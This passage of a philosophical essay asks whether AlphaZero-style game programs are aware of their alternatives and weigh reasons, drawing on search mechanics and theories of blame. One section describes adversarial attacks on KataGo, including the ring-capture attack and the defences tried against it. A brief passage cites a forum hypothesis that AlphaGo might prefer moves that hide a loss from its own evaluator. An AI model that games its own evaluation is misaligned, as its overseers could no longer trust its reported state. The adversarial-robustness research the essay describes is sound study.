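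The other reason is the timing. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake at move 79 but had not realised it until move 87, according to WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016). Lee's stone was already on the board by move 79, so a low prior could no longer keep the search from considering it. AlphaGo may have neglected some of the continuations, but it was also misjudging the current position. Its value network, the part that estimated the result, gave it about a 70 per cent chance of winning at move 79, and the estimate fell sharply only at move 87. Hassabis added that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant only that network's output.

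Move 78 was also Lee's move, so it was never one of AlphaGo's alternatives. If AlphaGo did not examine it before playing move 77, it still had a correct list of its own legal moves but was wrong about where one of them led. In Levy's terms, the fault would lie in its grasp of what was at stake in its options, not in a missing option.

### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that learns and searches much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker started with random settings and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not see its settings. The researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo, moved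 to stronger ones as the attacker improved, and later let KataGo search more.

When KataGo played without search, the first attacker won almost every game by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

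A new attacker, trained against the blocked version, exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won all 1,000 games against the unblocked KataGo without search, and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. In sets of 50 games, KataGo still lost 82 per cent with a million simulations per move and 72 per cent with ten million. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

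The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack by studying its games, then used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's network misjudges the ring. For most of a typical lost game it gives KataGo a better than 99 per cent chance of winning, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A search that relies on those estimates can visit the right move and still not favour it. KataGo probably doesn't lose mainly because it overlooks the moves that would save it, since ten million simulations are enough to visit each of the 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass) thousands of times. Extra simulations help when they reach positions in which the ring has already been captured, but by the time the search reaches them it may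 be too late to save the ring.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The old attacker won none of 50 games against a version trained this way and using 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version using 4,096 simulations per move.

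Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own training programme, which by then included more of these positions. For the second, the researchers alternated over nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training an attacker against the latest KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, which can more easily relate distant parts of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual type judges whether stones are safe by a local method that fails on large groups.

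The table gives the results of the ring attacks.

| Program attacked | Simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | none | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, first defence | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, first defence | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
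| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and search can sometimes make a large difference, as the 4 per cent result shows. But each defended program learned to beat the attacks it had met and still lost to variations that a human player would handle in the same way. Since changing the network did not fix the weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may never reach positions that neither side would steer towards.

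They also found an attack that does not use rings, which beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from capturing one back. It makes this blunder even though the program's built-in rules forbid the recapture and the network receives an input marking such moves as illegal.

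### How people come up with options

People don't have a complete list of what they can do, and they couldn't go through one if they did. John, at the button, could sing, lie down or phone his aunt. None of these options occurs to him, and it would be odd to say he rejected them.

The psychologists Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman (2017) studied what people leave out in this way, in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*. They asked people whether various events were possible, making some answer quickly and giving others time to reflect. Those who had to hurry were more likely to call immoral acts impossible, even though the acts were physically possible. The experiments concern judgments about possibility, and a hurried person might use "impossible" loosely to mean "out of the question". Still, the results fit the idea that people start with a set of possibilities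 that already excludes most immoral acts.

Phillips, Adam Morris and Cushman (2019) develop this idea in *How We Know What Not to Think*, arguing that the possibilities that come to mind tend to be likely and generally regarded as good. AlphaZero's prior similarly summarises which moves earlier searches favoured and directs the search towards them before any evaluation of the present position. AlphaZero therefore seems to have a functional analogue of this part of human thinking, although its prior comes only from what helped to win games, while moral standards help to shape which possibilities people consider.

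The difference matters for blame. If immoral acts tend to drop out first, the remaining options are mostly permissible, so a person who does something wrong will usually have had a permissible alternative in mind, or close to it, and will easily meet Levy's requirement. A planner whose prior reflects only success may not meet it, because its search might concentrate on harmful actions if those had worked best, and leave the harmless ones unvisited.

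Chandra Sripada goes further in *Free will and the construction of options* (2016), arguing that human freedom lies largely in constructing options before choosing among them. Philosophers usually describe decisions as if the agent already had her options and only had to choose. Sripada argues that people are freer than simple animals because they can construct so many more options. John, for example, might think of options that nobody gave him, such as putting a note on the button or asking Mary to step off the treadmill so that he can find out what the button does.

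By this standard, AlphaZero has little freedom in choosing a move, because its programmers settled the options in advance. Its search does combine single moves into plans that nobody wrote down for it, such as sacrificing a bishop to open a line and attack the king ten moves later. This is a kind of construction, and in Go or chess it can be highly original. But AlphaZero can only combine moves from the grid, and it commits to one move at a time, whereas the people Sripada describes can add new kinds of action to their options.

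### Moves that more search would have found

Suppose a good move had a prior of 1 in 10,000 and the search stopped after 800 simulations without visiting it, though a longer search would have found it. Was the program aware of that move?

Philosophers disagree about the corresponding human case, in which someone fails to notice what she could have noticed. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Fernando Rudy discusses Gideon Rosen's example of a surgeon who orders type B blood for a type A patient because she did not double-check the chart. Those who think blame requires actual awareness hold that she had no direct control over her ignorance, because people do not remember or notice things intentionally. They therefore blame her only if her ignorance resulted from knowingly neglecting a precaution.

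Rudy rejects the assumption that people never directly control their ignorance. He thinks the relevant control depends on a person's capacities, not just on what she does knowingly and intentionally, so the surgeon can be directly to blame for not remembering the chart. He admits that he has no decisive argument against someone who insists on the stricter idea of control. But he argues that it would excuse nearly everybody, and that anyone who wants to keep our ordinary judgments of blame has reason to prefer his view.

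George Sher reaches a similar conclusion in a book reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In one of his examples, Joliet hears noises downstairs, panics and shoots her son, mistaking him for a burglar. Sher holds her responsible even though she was unaware that she was acting wrongly. In his view, someone who unknowingly does wrong is responsible if she had evidence that the act was wrong, if her failure to recognise this fell below a standard that applied to her, and if the failure came from the attitudes and traits that make her who she is. The standard covers only what she could have recognised and needed to recognise to meet her obligations. The reviewer agrees that awareness is not always necessary for responsibility but wonders whether our reactions to such cases concern a single kind of responsibility. For example, we might hold a careless ferry pilot responsible in the sense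 that he should lose his licence, without knowing whether he deserves his friends' blame.

Neither Sher nor Rudy claims that these people were aware of what they missed. Rudy calls the surgeon ignorant, and Sher's condition for such cases begins with the agent being unaware. They dispute only whether being unaware excuses the agent. So even on their views, the program was not aware of a move that a longer search would have found, but they would say an agent might still have to answer for it.

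Being able to evaluate an unvisited move is not like having a dispositional belief about it, which would already be stored and ready to surface. A person who could work out that 17 × 24 is 408 did not already believe it before doing the calculation. She had only the ability to form the belief. The program does store that the unvisited move is legal and has a low prior, which might pass for a functional analogue of knowing that the move is available. But it has no result for the move, and so nothing that could pass for an understanding of where the move leads.

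Another problem with counting moves that only a longer search would find is that AlphaZero would then be aware of every legal move in every position, and the notion would no longer separate the moves it is aware of from the rest. The bonus of an unvisited move grows without limit as the search continues, so with enough simulations the search would try any legal move with a prior above zero. A defender of this view would have to limit the length of the search, and the obvious limit is the search the program could have run in the time it had.

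Sher's limit similarly depends on the agent's own capacities. An amateur would see the ring attack coming, but KataGo usually misses it even with an hour's search. By Sher's standard, what an amateur would notice does not settle what KataGo could have detected. The comparison is limited because his standard also requires that the agent failed to meet obligations, and a program playing Go has none.

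Most missed moves do not matter for Levy's requirement, because one permissible alternative is enough to meet it. The dispute between Levy and the capacity theorists would affect the verdict only if a planner's search had visited no permissible action.

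## What the search changes in the choice

A program could examine thousands of moves and then play the one it would have played anyway. The alternatives it examined would then resemble Jones's belief about Black, which had no effect on what he did. Whether AlphaZero's comparison of moves affects its choice depends partly on the program's structure and partly on what happens when researchers switch the search off.

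### Choosing and looking up

The computer scientist John McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, describes choice as having two stages. The agent first computes its possible actions and what each would lead to, then decides which result is preferable and performs the action that leads there. He writes Result(a, s) for the situation that follows if the agent does action a in situation s. An agent with two possible actions does a1 if it prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and otherwise does a2. In his example, greedy John always prefers to be richer, so he does the action that would leave him with $2 million rather than the one that would leave him with $1 million.

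Greedy John's preference settles what he will do, and anyone who knew it could predict his choice. But to make the choice, he has to work out what would follow from both actions, including the one he will not perform. McCarthy thinks this is the most basic part of human free will and is compatible with determinism. He treats knowing that one has choices as a further matter, and says praise and blame also need more structure.

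An agent that reacts directly to its situation has no free will in this sense. McCarthy suspects that a frog flicking its tongue at a fly does not compare catching the fly with leaving it. Blinking to protect the eye involves no choice either, but someone who weighs the risk of an eye injury before walking through bushes is choosing.

McCarthy then compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. The usual kind considers its possible moves. The other could simply look up its move in a table, because the game has few enough positions for a programmer to store a move for each one. Both programs would play identically, yet McCarthy holds that only the one that considers its moves has free will in his sense. He also gives a real example, Ken Thompson's programs for chess endgames with five or fewer pieces, which used tables instead of looking ahead.

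If he is right, no record of AlphaZero's games could show whether it weighs alternatives. The table responds to every position just as well, so both programs would pass a test of control that looked only at what an agent would do in nearby situations. But the difference in structure matters for awareness of alternatives, because Levy's requirement concerns what the agent believes when it acts, and a table with one move per position contains nothing about any other move. The program that reads it doesn't compare moves, even if whoever made the table did.

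AlphaZero fits the two-stage theory only roughly. It combines the stages, since the scores it has already found determine which positions it generates next. It also picks the most-visited move instead of the one with the best predicted result. But it works out where several moves lead, and its choice depends on what it finds. MuZero's hidden states don't disqualify it, because McCarthy says the results an agent computes are only approximations to real situations.

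### Switching the search off

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which chose the move with the highest prior, in a tournament that also included the full program. The raw network had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the full program, with five seconds per move, had 5,185. Elo ratings estimate playing strength from results, and a player rated 200 points above another should win about 75 per cent of the games between them. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the raw network would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program.

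The raw network was still a strong player. It was rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison in chess and adds an intermediate case. It tests three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. The first version uses only the network's move probabilities. The second, the intermediate case, uses only the network's values, presumably by scoring the position after each legal move and playing the best move. The third runs 400 simulations per move. The table gives their ratings from a tournament in which each pair of players played 400 games. These ratings are on a different scale from the Go ratings.

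| Program | Move probabilities only | Values only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

AlphaZero gained 215 points from comparing positions one move ahead and another 478 from the full search. Leela gained 126 and 440. The values and the probabilities come from different outputs of the network, so some of the gain from the one-move comparison may reflect which output is better trained. But most of the improvement came from looking further than one move ahead.

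Ratings don't measure how often the search changed the move. One blunder can lose a game of chess, so a search that changed the network's choice only once or twice a game could still raise the rating a lot. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that searches that use little compute may mostly repeat the network's initial preference.

The comparison may contribute to the choice even when the search and the raw network agree. Suppose a woman feels inclined to accept a job, spends an evening thinking about the other offers, and then accepts it. She would have accepted it anyway, but that thought was part of how she came to accept it. Similarly, AlphaZero takes its move from the visit counts even when the network already favoured that move. On Sartorio's view, what actually produced an action matters more than what would have produced it otherwise, so agreement alone would not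 show that the comparison contributed nothing. It would contribute very little if almost every simulation followed the same move, because the search would then provide hardly any information about the others.

### Games in which search matters less

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the uses of search in MuZero and tested the program on eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the control of simulated bodies, and Go on a 9×9 board.

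MuZero normally uses search to choose moves during training, to set the targets that its network learns from, and to choose moves in tests after training. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions that lacked some of these uses. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained program and 100 is the score of full MuZero.

| Use of deep search | Median score over the eight tasks |
|---|---|
| None (one step of look-ahead for the training targets) | 46.7 |
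| Training targets only | 68.5 |
| Choosing moves in training only | 66.7 |
| Both uses in training, none in testing | 90.3 |
| Training and testing | 100 |

A program that had searched throughout its training kept about 90 per cent of its median performance when it stopped searching, but the effect varied widely by task. In small-board Go against an opponent that plays like a strong amateur, the program won 72 per cent of its games with search and 40 per cent without. It solved 97 per cent of Sokoban puzzles with search and 85 per cent without. Search during testing made no real difference in the Atari game Hero, but removing it cut the score to about a third in a task that involves swinging a jointed pendulum upright.

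The same search procedure can therefore make a large difference in one task and almost none in another. More search does not always help. At 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points below the score with the usual number. Hamrick and colleagues also tried a search that expanded moves evenly, without using the priors. It did far worse than the raw network, even with a perfect simulator of the task. They suspect that the network's values are less reliable for moves it rarely makes, so a program that considers all moves may choose worse because of errors in those values.

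### Strong chess without a search tree

McCarthy noted that a lookup table for all of chess is infeasible, and he conjectured that successful chess programs must therefore choose in his sense. But a neural network might succeed without either such a table or choosing in his sense, because it can respond to positions that were not in its training.

Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second scoring each legal move. They trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on about 15 billion of these scores. They also compared three ways of choosing a move, which differ in how closely they fit the two-stage theory.

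| What the network estimates | What the program does | Puzzles solved by small networks |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a position | Works out the position after each legal move and compares the values | 77.5% |
| The value of a move | Compares the values of all legal moves without working out the resulting positions | 83.3% |
| The move Stockfish would choose | Plays the most probable one | 65.7% |

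A program that works out the resulting positions follows the two-stage theory exactly, though it looks only one move ahead. Predicting Stockfish's move is closest to a direct reaction. A network that scores moves falls between the two and is harder to classify. Its program compares every alternative before it acts, so the alternatives affect the choice, but it never works out where any of them leads. This resembles a theory McCarthy considered, in which an agent prefers one action to another without comparing their results, though he doubted that it could represent ordinary preferences.

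Ruoss and colleagues found that scoring moves did better largely because it had more data, since each position supplies about 30 scored moves but only one best move. The scores in the table therefore don't show which method is best.

Their largest network of this kind reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 in the tournament against other programs. They suggest the ratings differ because people often resign lost positions that a program would play on, ratings from separate groups of players are hard to compare, and programs may punish the network's tactical mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) therefore calls such networks "master" rather than "grandmaster".

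Without search, these networks could also fail to finish a won game. In one game against a person, the smallest of the three main networks could force checkmate in three moves or in five. It gave both options the highest possible score and started on the slower one. Because the network has no memory of its earlier moves, it might switch back and forth between winning plans and never complete either. The researchers added a rule that lets Stockfish choose the move when a network rates all of its top five moves as almost certain to win, so the programs they tested occasionally relied on search.

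Networks have since become stronger, but search is still useful. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network, choosing each move in a single pass, won all five games against a person rated above 2100. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that search raises the rating of a weaker program, ChessLFM, from 1,687 to 2,001. Each move takes about 30 times as long with search, and two networks in the same comparison still play slightly better in a single pass. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network that plays strongly by itself and also improves Leela when used in its search. Versions of Leela with this type of network finished ahead of Stockfish in several tournaments.

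These networks count against McCarthy's conjecture unless they look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) finds signs that one Leela network does, so a network may plan even without explicit search.

McCarthy's own proposal for testing apes shows how hard it is to tell from outside. An ape moves a lever that sends a prize bouncing off six baffles to either the ape or a rival. The experimenter can set each baffle in two ways, which gives 64 combinations, and the ape practises on 32 of them. If it then gets the other 32 right without further practice, McCarthy thinks it would be reasonable to conclude that it can predict the bounces.

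The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained passes a similar test. It solved 95.4 per cent of the chess puzzles, although only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. By the same reasoning, it predicts the consequences of its moves, but it might instead have learned a complicated rule that links features of a position to good moves. The tic-tac-toe table shows why success alone is not enough to infer how an ape or a network made its choice.

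### The search as an optimisation problem

Grill and colleagues (2020) prove in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that AlphaZero's visit counts approximately solve an optimisation problem. This might seem to show that AlphaZero doesn't weigh moves even when it searches.

Suppose the program has to divide its choice among the legal moves, giving each move a share y, with the shares adding up to 1. The problem is to find the shares that make this quantity as large as possible:

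Σ q · y − λ Σ p · log(p / y)

Here q is a move's mean value from the search and p is its prior. The first sum is the average value the program would get by picking moves at random in these proportions, so it is larger when moves with high means have larger shares. The second sum is a penalty that is zero when the shares equal the priors and grows as they differ more. The penalty's weight, λ, equals c · √N / (m + N), where N is the number of visits so far, m is the number of legal moves, and c is the constant from the selection rule.

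With no penalty, the best solution would give the entire share to the move with the highest mean, and with an enormous penalty it would match the priors. In between, each move's share is λ · p / (α − q), where λ is the weight of the penalty, p is the move's prior, q is its mean, and α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1.

In the earlier example, moves A, B and C had priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If their means stay at 0.10, 0.05 and 0.35, and c is 1.5, the best shares are as follows.

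| Simulations | λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.35 | 53% | 23% | 24% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 40% | 17% | 42% |
| 800 | 0.05 | 12% | 5% | 83% |

As before, C overtakes A at about 50 simulations, and by 800 the search results dominate.

AlphaZero never computes these shares. Grill and colleagues show that its selection rule always sends the next simulation through the move whose extra visit would increase the quantity fastest. They add one imaginary visit to every move to avoid dividing by zero. If the best shares stayed fixed, the actual shares would come within (m − 1) / (m + N) of them for m moves and N simulations, or less than 4 percentage points for three moves and 50 simulations. In a real search, the means keep changing, so the best shares change while the visit counts are still approaching them.

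Visit counts can lag some way behind the best shares to give each move. If the last simulation shows that a move wins, the best shares change at once, but the move's visit count rises by only one. Grill and colleagues built a version of MuZero that calculates the best shares exactly and uses them instead. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, it did much better than the original with five simulations per move, but the two did about equally well with 24 or more.

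The equation takes the values q as inputs, and AlphaZero gets them by generating positions, scoring them and averaging the results. Even the version that uses the exact solution has to run a tree search first. The equation describes how the program combines those results with the priors, so the program still compares moves even when it chooses by solving an equation.

The equation also doesn't show that the program weighs its options. Many processes maximise or minimise something without comparing alternatives. A soap film stretched across a wire loop, for example, settles into the surface with the smallest area. Grill and colleagues connect AlphaZero with learning methods that solve similar problems by using a trained network, rather than a search, to estimate the values. The equation doesn't specify how a program gets q, and that determines whether the program looks at where its options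 lead.

The equation shows that the prior influences the choice less as the search goes on. AlphaZero resembles a person who needs a strong reason to depart from habit, but a weaker one the longer she has thought. McCarthy (2000) wrote that free will is "not an all-or-nothing thing", and AlphaZero shifts gradually from an immediate response toward a comparison as the number of simulations grows.

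### Training and habit

The immediate response is learned from earlier searches, so AlphaGo Zero "becomes its own teacher" (DeepMind, 2017). A move that once took hundreds of simulations to find may later have the highest prior before the search begins.

McCarthy describes human practice in similar terms. He says one effect of practising an action is to replace deliberate choice with an immediate response. A learner driver may think about whether to brake, while an experienced driver simply brakes. On McCarthy's theory, the experienced driver is not exercising free will at that moment.

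People may still be blameworthy for what they do by habit. Suppose a driver once worked out that the police never watch a certain stop sign, and now she drives through it every morning without thinking. She seems blameworthy, and there are two ways to explain why. She still has a dispositional belief that she could stop, which would surface if a passenger asked her. She also chose, on the first few mornings, to do something she could expect to become a habit.

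The raw network has only a weak counterpart to the driver's belief. Its probabilities for the moves it ranks lower reflect how earlier searches divided their visits, but they don't include the replies and continuations that made a move look good or bad. The driver can also start thinking again when something unusual happens, such as a child stepping into the road. The raw network can only make another immediate response, which may be poor in unfamiliar conditions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues drops towards amateur level in Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. The full AlphaZero is more like the driver because it can use search to check its immediate response.

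The other explanation relies on the driver's earlier choice, so it would apply to the raw network only if the network's training also contained a suitable choice. In the chess experiment, Stockfish did the searching and the network learned from its scores, so the network had not made the comparison itself.

AlphaGo Zero has a better claim, because it learned from its own searches, made with earlier versions of its network. Even so, it has never searched most of the positions in a new game. *Beyond Search-Imitation* also points out that the training games contain positions that a player with search reaches, whereas a weaker player without search reaches different ones. The network then has to apply what it learned from one set of positions to another.

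More importantly, each earlier search estimated who would win the game in progress. Nothing in it represented how the chosen move would affect the network's later play, so no search was about whether to acquire a habit. The driver could foresee what her mornings at the stop sign would lead to, and could have decided against it. Earlier weighing can count towards responsibility for a later, unconsidered action if the agent could foresee that kind of action when she made the earlier choice. AlphaGo Zero's searches explain why its raw network plays as well as it does, but they do not meet that condition.

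## What the scores stand for

The value AlphaZero gives a position is only a forecast of the game's result. A win counts as +1 whether it takes three moves or sixty, and however badly the opponent wanted to win. The priors and visit counts also reflect only which moves tend to win.

The program also acts on the forecast, which can differ from its real chances of winning. A forum post, *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?*, suggests as one hypothesis that AlphaGo, in a lost position, would rate moves that hide the loss from its value network above moves that actually improve its chances.

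Suppose somebody wires a chessboard so that capturing a knight gives a person in the next room an electric shock. AlphaZero would capture the knight whenever its search favoured the capture. Its tree would contain plenty of harmless moves, but the shock would not affect any score. This resembles Levy's case of the grandfather and the peanut butter, except that somebody could have told the grandfather about the allergy. AlphaZero's network has no input for anything that happens to people, so nobody could tell it about the wire.

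AlphaZero doesn't represent any of its moves as better or worse for anyone. That could be a problem with what the scores measure, which a designer might fix by adding a score for harm. Or it could be a problem with using numbers at all, if comparing scores is not a way of weighing reasons.

### Comparing scores and comparing consequences

In *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005), the computer scientist David McAllester says it is fair to say that a chess program "considers options" and "evaluates consequences", though he grants that this is a rather high-level description.

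McCarthy (2000) also credits chess programs with considering alternatives, but he notes that the usual program just scores each move in turn and plays the one with the highest score. People, including chess players, usually compare the consequences of their choices in detail. A player may prefer one position to another because it gives her rook an open file (a column without pawns in the way), without having to put a number on either position.

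AlphaZero chooses by visit count, so it doesn't quite fit McCarthy's description, but it compares moves using just as little information about them. In the earlier example with three moves, C's mean was 0.35 and A's was 0.10. Perhaps C won a pawn while A protected the king. Such details may have affected the value of each position, but the selection rule compares moves only by their means, priors and visits.

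Levy requires agents to grasp the significance of their alternatives. A ranking alone doesn't provide that, though numbers may be enough for making the choice. Suppose a woman breaks a promise to meet a friend because she stops to help an injured cyclist. She is sure that helping was right, but she phones her friend to apologise because the promise still counted for something. If she had only a score of 9 for helping and 4 for keeping the appointment, she would know what to do but not that she owed her friend an apology.

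### Calculation without judgment

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, drew a similar contrast between deciding and choosing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He uses "deciding" for a kind of calculation that a programmer can in principle write down. Choosing, for him, takes judgment, which can draw on emotions and compare very different things without converting them to a common measure. In his terms, AlphaZero decides on its moves but does not choose them.

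Weizenbaum worried mainly about what people would hand over to computers. He allowed that a computer might reach correct decisions even in a court of law, but thought it would reach them on a basis no human being should accept. His contrast therefore doesn't depend on computers performing badly, so AlphaZero's victories are no evidence against it.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith draws a related distinction between reckoning and judgment. Reckoning is skilled calculation, which computers do very well. Judgment is careful thought by someone with ethical commitments, who holds her ideas answerable to the world and cares whether they are true. Further training may improve KataGo's mistaken forecasts in the ring attack, but on Smith's view the program does not care whether they are right.

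John Searle's objection goes further, since it would deny that the program understands chess at all. In a 1999 review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he imagined a man locked in a room who does not know how to play chess. People outside pass him symbols that, unknown to him, describe positions on a chessboard. He looks up the symbols in a rule book and passes back the ones it prescribes, which describe good moves. He seems to the people outside to be playing well, but he understands nothing about chess. Searle concludes that merely running such a program doesn't make a computer understand chess either. A blog post about the debate, *Computers won't be reading Plato any time soon, Part 2*, reports Searle's view that Deep Blue is unintelligent in the same way as a pocket calculator.

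The chess room adapts Searle's better-known thought experiment from 1980, in which he follows rules for answering questions in Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Chinese Room Argument*, the narrow conclusion is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language without producing real understanding. The article traces the older idea of a person carrying out a chess program by hand to Turing, who reported in 1948 that he had written such a program.

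Critics often reply that the man is only one part of the room, so his ignorance doesn't show what the whole system understands. The chess room also leaves out where the rule book came from. Presumably somebody who knew chess wrote it, and the symbols got their meaning from that person. AlphaZero learned its values from millions of games, not from a rule book someone wrote.

### Goals that come from learning

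*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) argues that this kind of history can make a program an agent. Butlin starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever there are red pellets in front of it. The bird pecks at the pellets, finds them good to eat and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. Dretske says that the state now represents red pellets and that the pecking is an action, because the bird learned to peck in that state partly as a result of the state's connection with pellets.

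Butlin thinks the theory counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels photographs, also learns to respond selectively to its inputs. During training, it receives an image, produces a label and then receives the correct label. It seems wrong to call AlexNet an agent, since it has no goal. A heart also has a function, which it can perform well or badly, without being an agent.

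In Butlin's view, AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet's label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program's actions affect the situations it encounters, and its feedback is a reward instead of the correct answer. To do well, it must learn to reach situations from which it can get more reward.

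A common method, Q-learning, shows how this works. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there according to the current estimates, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose that picking up a key in a video game earns no points but lets the player open a treasure room. The program's current estimate is 2 for picking up the key and 50 for the best action once it has the key. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 45 − 2 = 43, so the program raises its estimate for picking up the key and comes to favour that action because of what it leads to.

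Butlin counts something as an agent if it produces some of its outputs through a learning process that is sensitive to instrumental value in this way. It remains an agent after training stops, because its outputs still result from that process. But a program that only plans, using a model its programmers supplied, is not an agent, because it hasn't learned anything.

AlphaZero seems to qualify even though its programmers gave it the rules. Its values and priors come from games in which its own moves affected the later positions and the result. The method resembles Monte Carlo control, which Butlin accepts and which estimates the value of an action by averaging the rewards that followed it. A minimax program with handwritten scores would not qualify, however deeply it searched, and neither would the chess networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's scores. Butlin considers this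 kind of case and denies that a network is an agent if it merely learns to copy an agent.

This gives a partial answer to Searle. If AlphaZero's value for a position is 0.9 and the program regularly loses from there, training lowers the value. The value is therefore right or wrong whether or not anyone reads it as a forecast, which is a good reason to say it is about winning. Searle could reply that the man in the room could also do the training by hand and still learn nothing about chess. Butlin's account doesn't rule this out, because it is about the most basic kind of agency, not understanding. Having a goal in Butlin's sense doesn't meet Smith's standard either, since a program can have one without caring about anything.

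Butlin goes further in a 2023 article, which Dung quotes and disputes in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. Some reinforcement learners learn a model of their actions' outcomes and use it to choose what to do. Butlin claims that they act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals", and so act for reasons. If he is right, comparing scores can be a way of weighing reasons, and the reason for a move would be that it leads to a win.

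Dung replies that this describes only a form of goal-directed control, while philosophers usually expect more of someone who acts for reasons. In his view, reasons must either be the system's own beliefs, or something close to beliefs, or be represented by such states. Among other things, the information in these states must be fairly independent of any particular motive, so that the system can combine it with different motives. He adds that acting for reasons may require reflecting on them and endorsing or rejecting them.

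MuZero shows why independence from a particular motive matters. If somebody wanted it to prolong a game for a child's sake, its hidden states might lack the necessary information. A human player who knows the position can use the same knowledge to win, to lose on purpose or to teach. Dung thinks it conceivable that some present or near-future systems of this type meet his conditions for belief, but MuZero's training gives no particular reason to expect this.

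AlphaZero therefore weighs reasons only in a limited sense. It has a goal, and its search compares moves by how well they serve that goal. This is more than a calculator does, but the comparison leaves out most of what a person could say for or against each option.

### Robots that predict danger

Other planners do score harm. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a robot that simulates its possible actions and predicts how dangerous each would be for itself and for others nearby. In their imaginary example, a person is walking towards a hole, and the program rates the danger of each of the robot's four possible actions from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

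| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the program chooses an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise, it chooses whatever is least dangerous for the person. Here it would send the robot ahead and right, although standing still would be safer for the robot.

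The researchers tested this with small wheeled robots in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Robot A ran the planner, received the hole's position and tracked the other robots. Robot H stood in for the person and could not detect the hole. Every half second, the planner simulated about 30 possible actions up to ten seconds ahead, assuming H would keep going in a straight line.

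When A was alone, it avoided the hole and reached its goal in every run. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route and drove into H's path, which triggered H's collision avoidance and turned it away. A then continued to its goal. This also worked every time.

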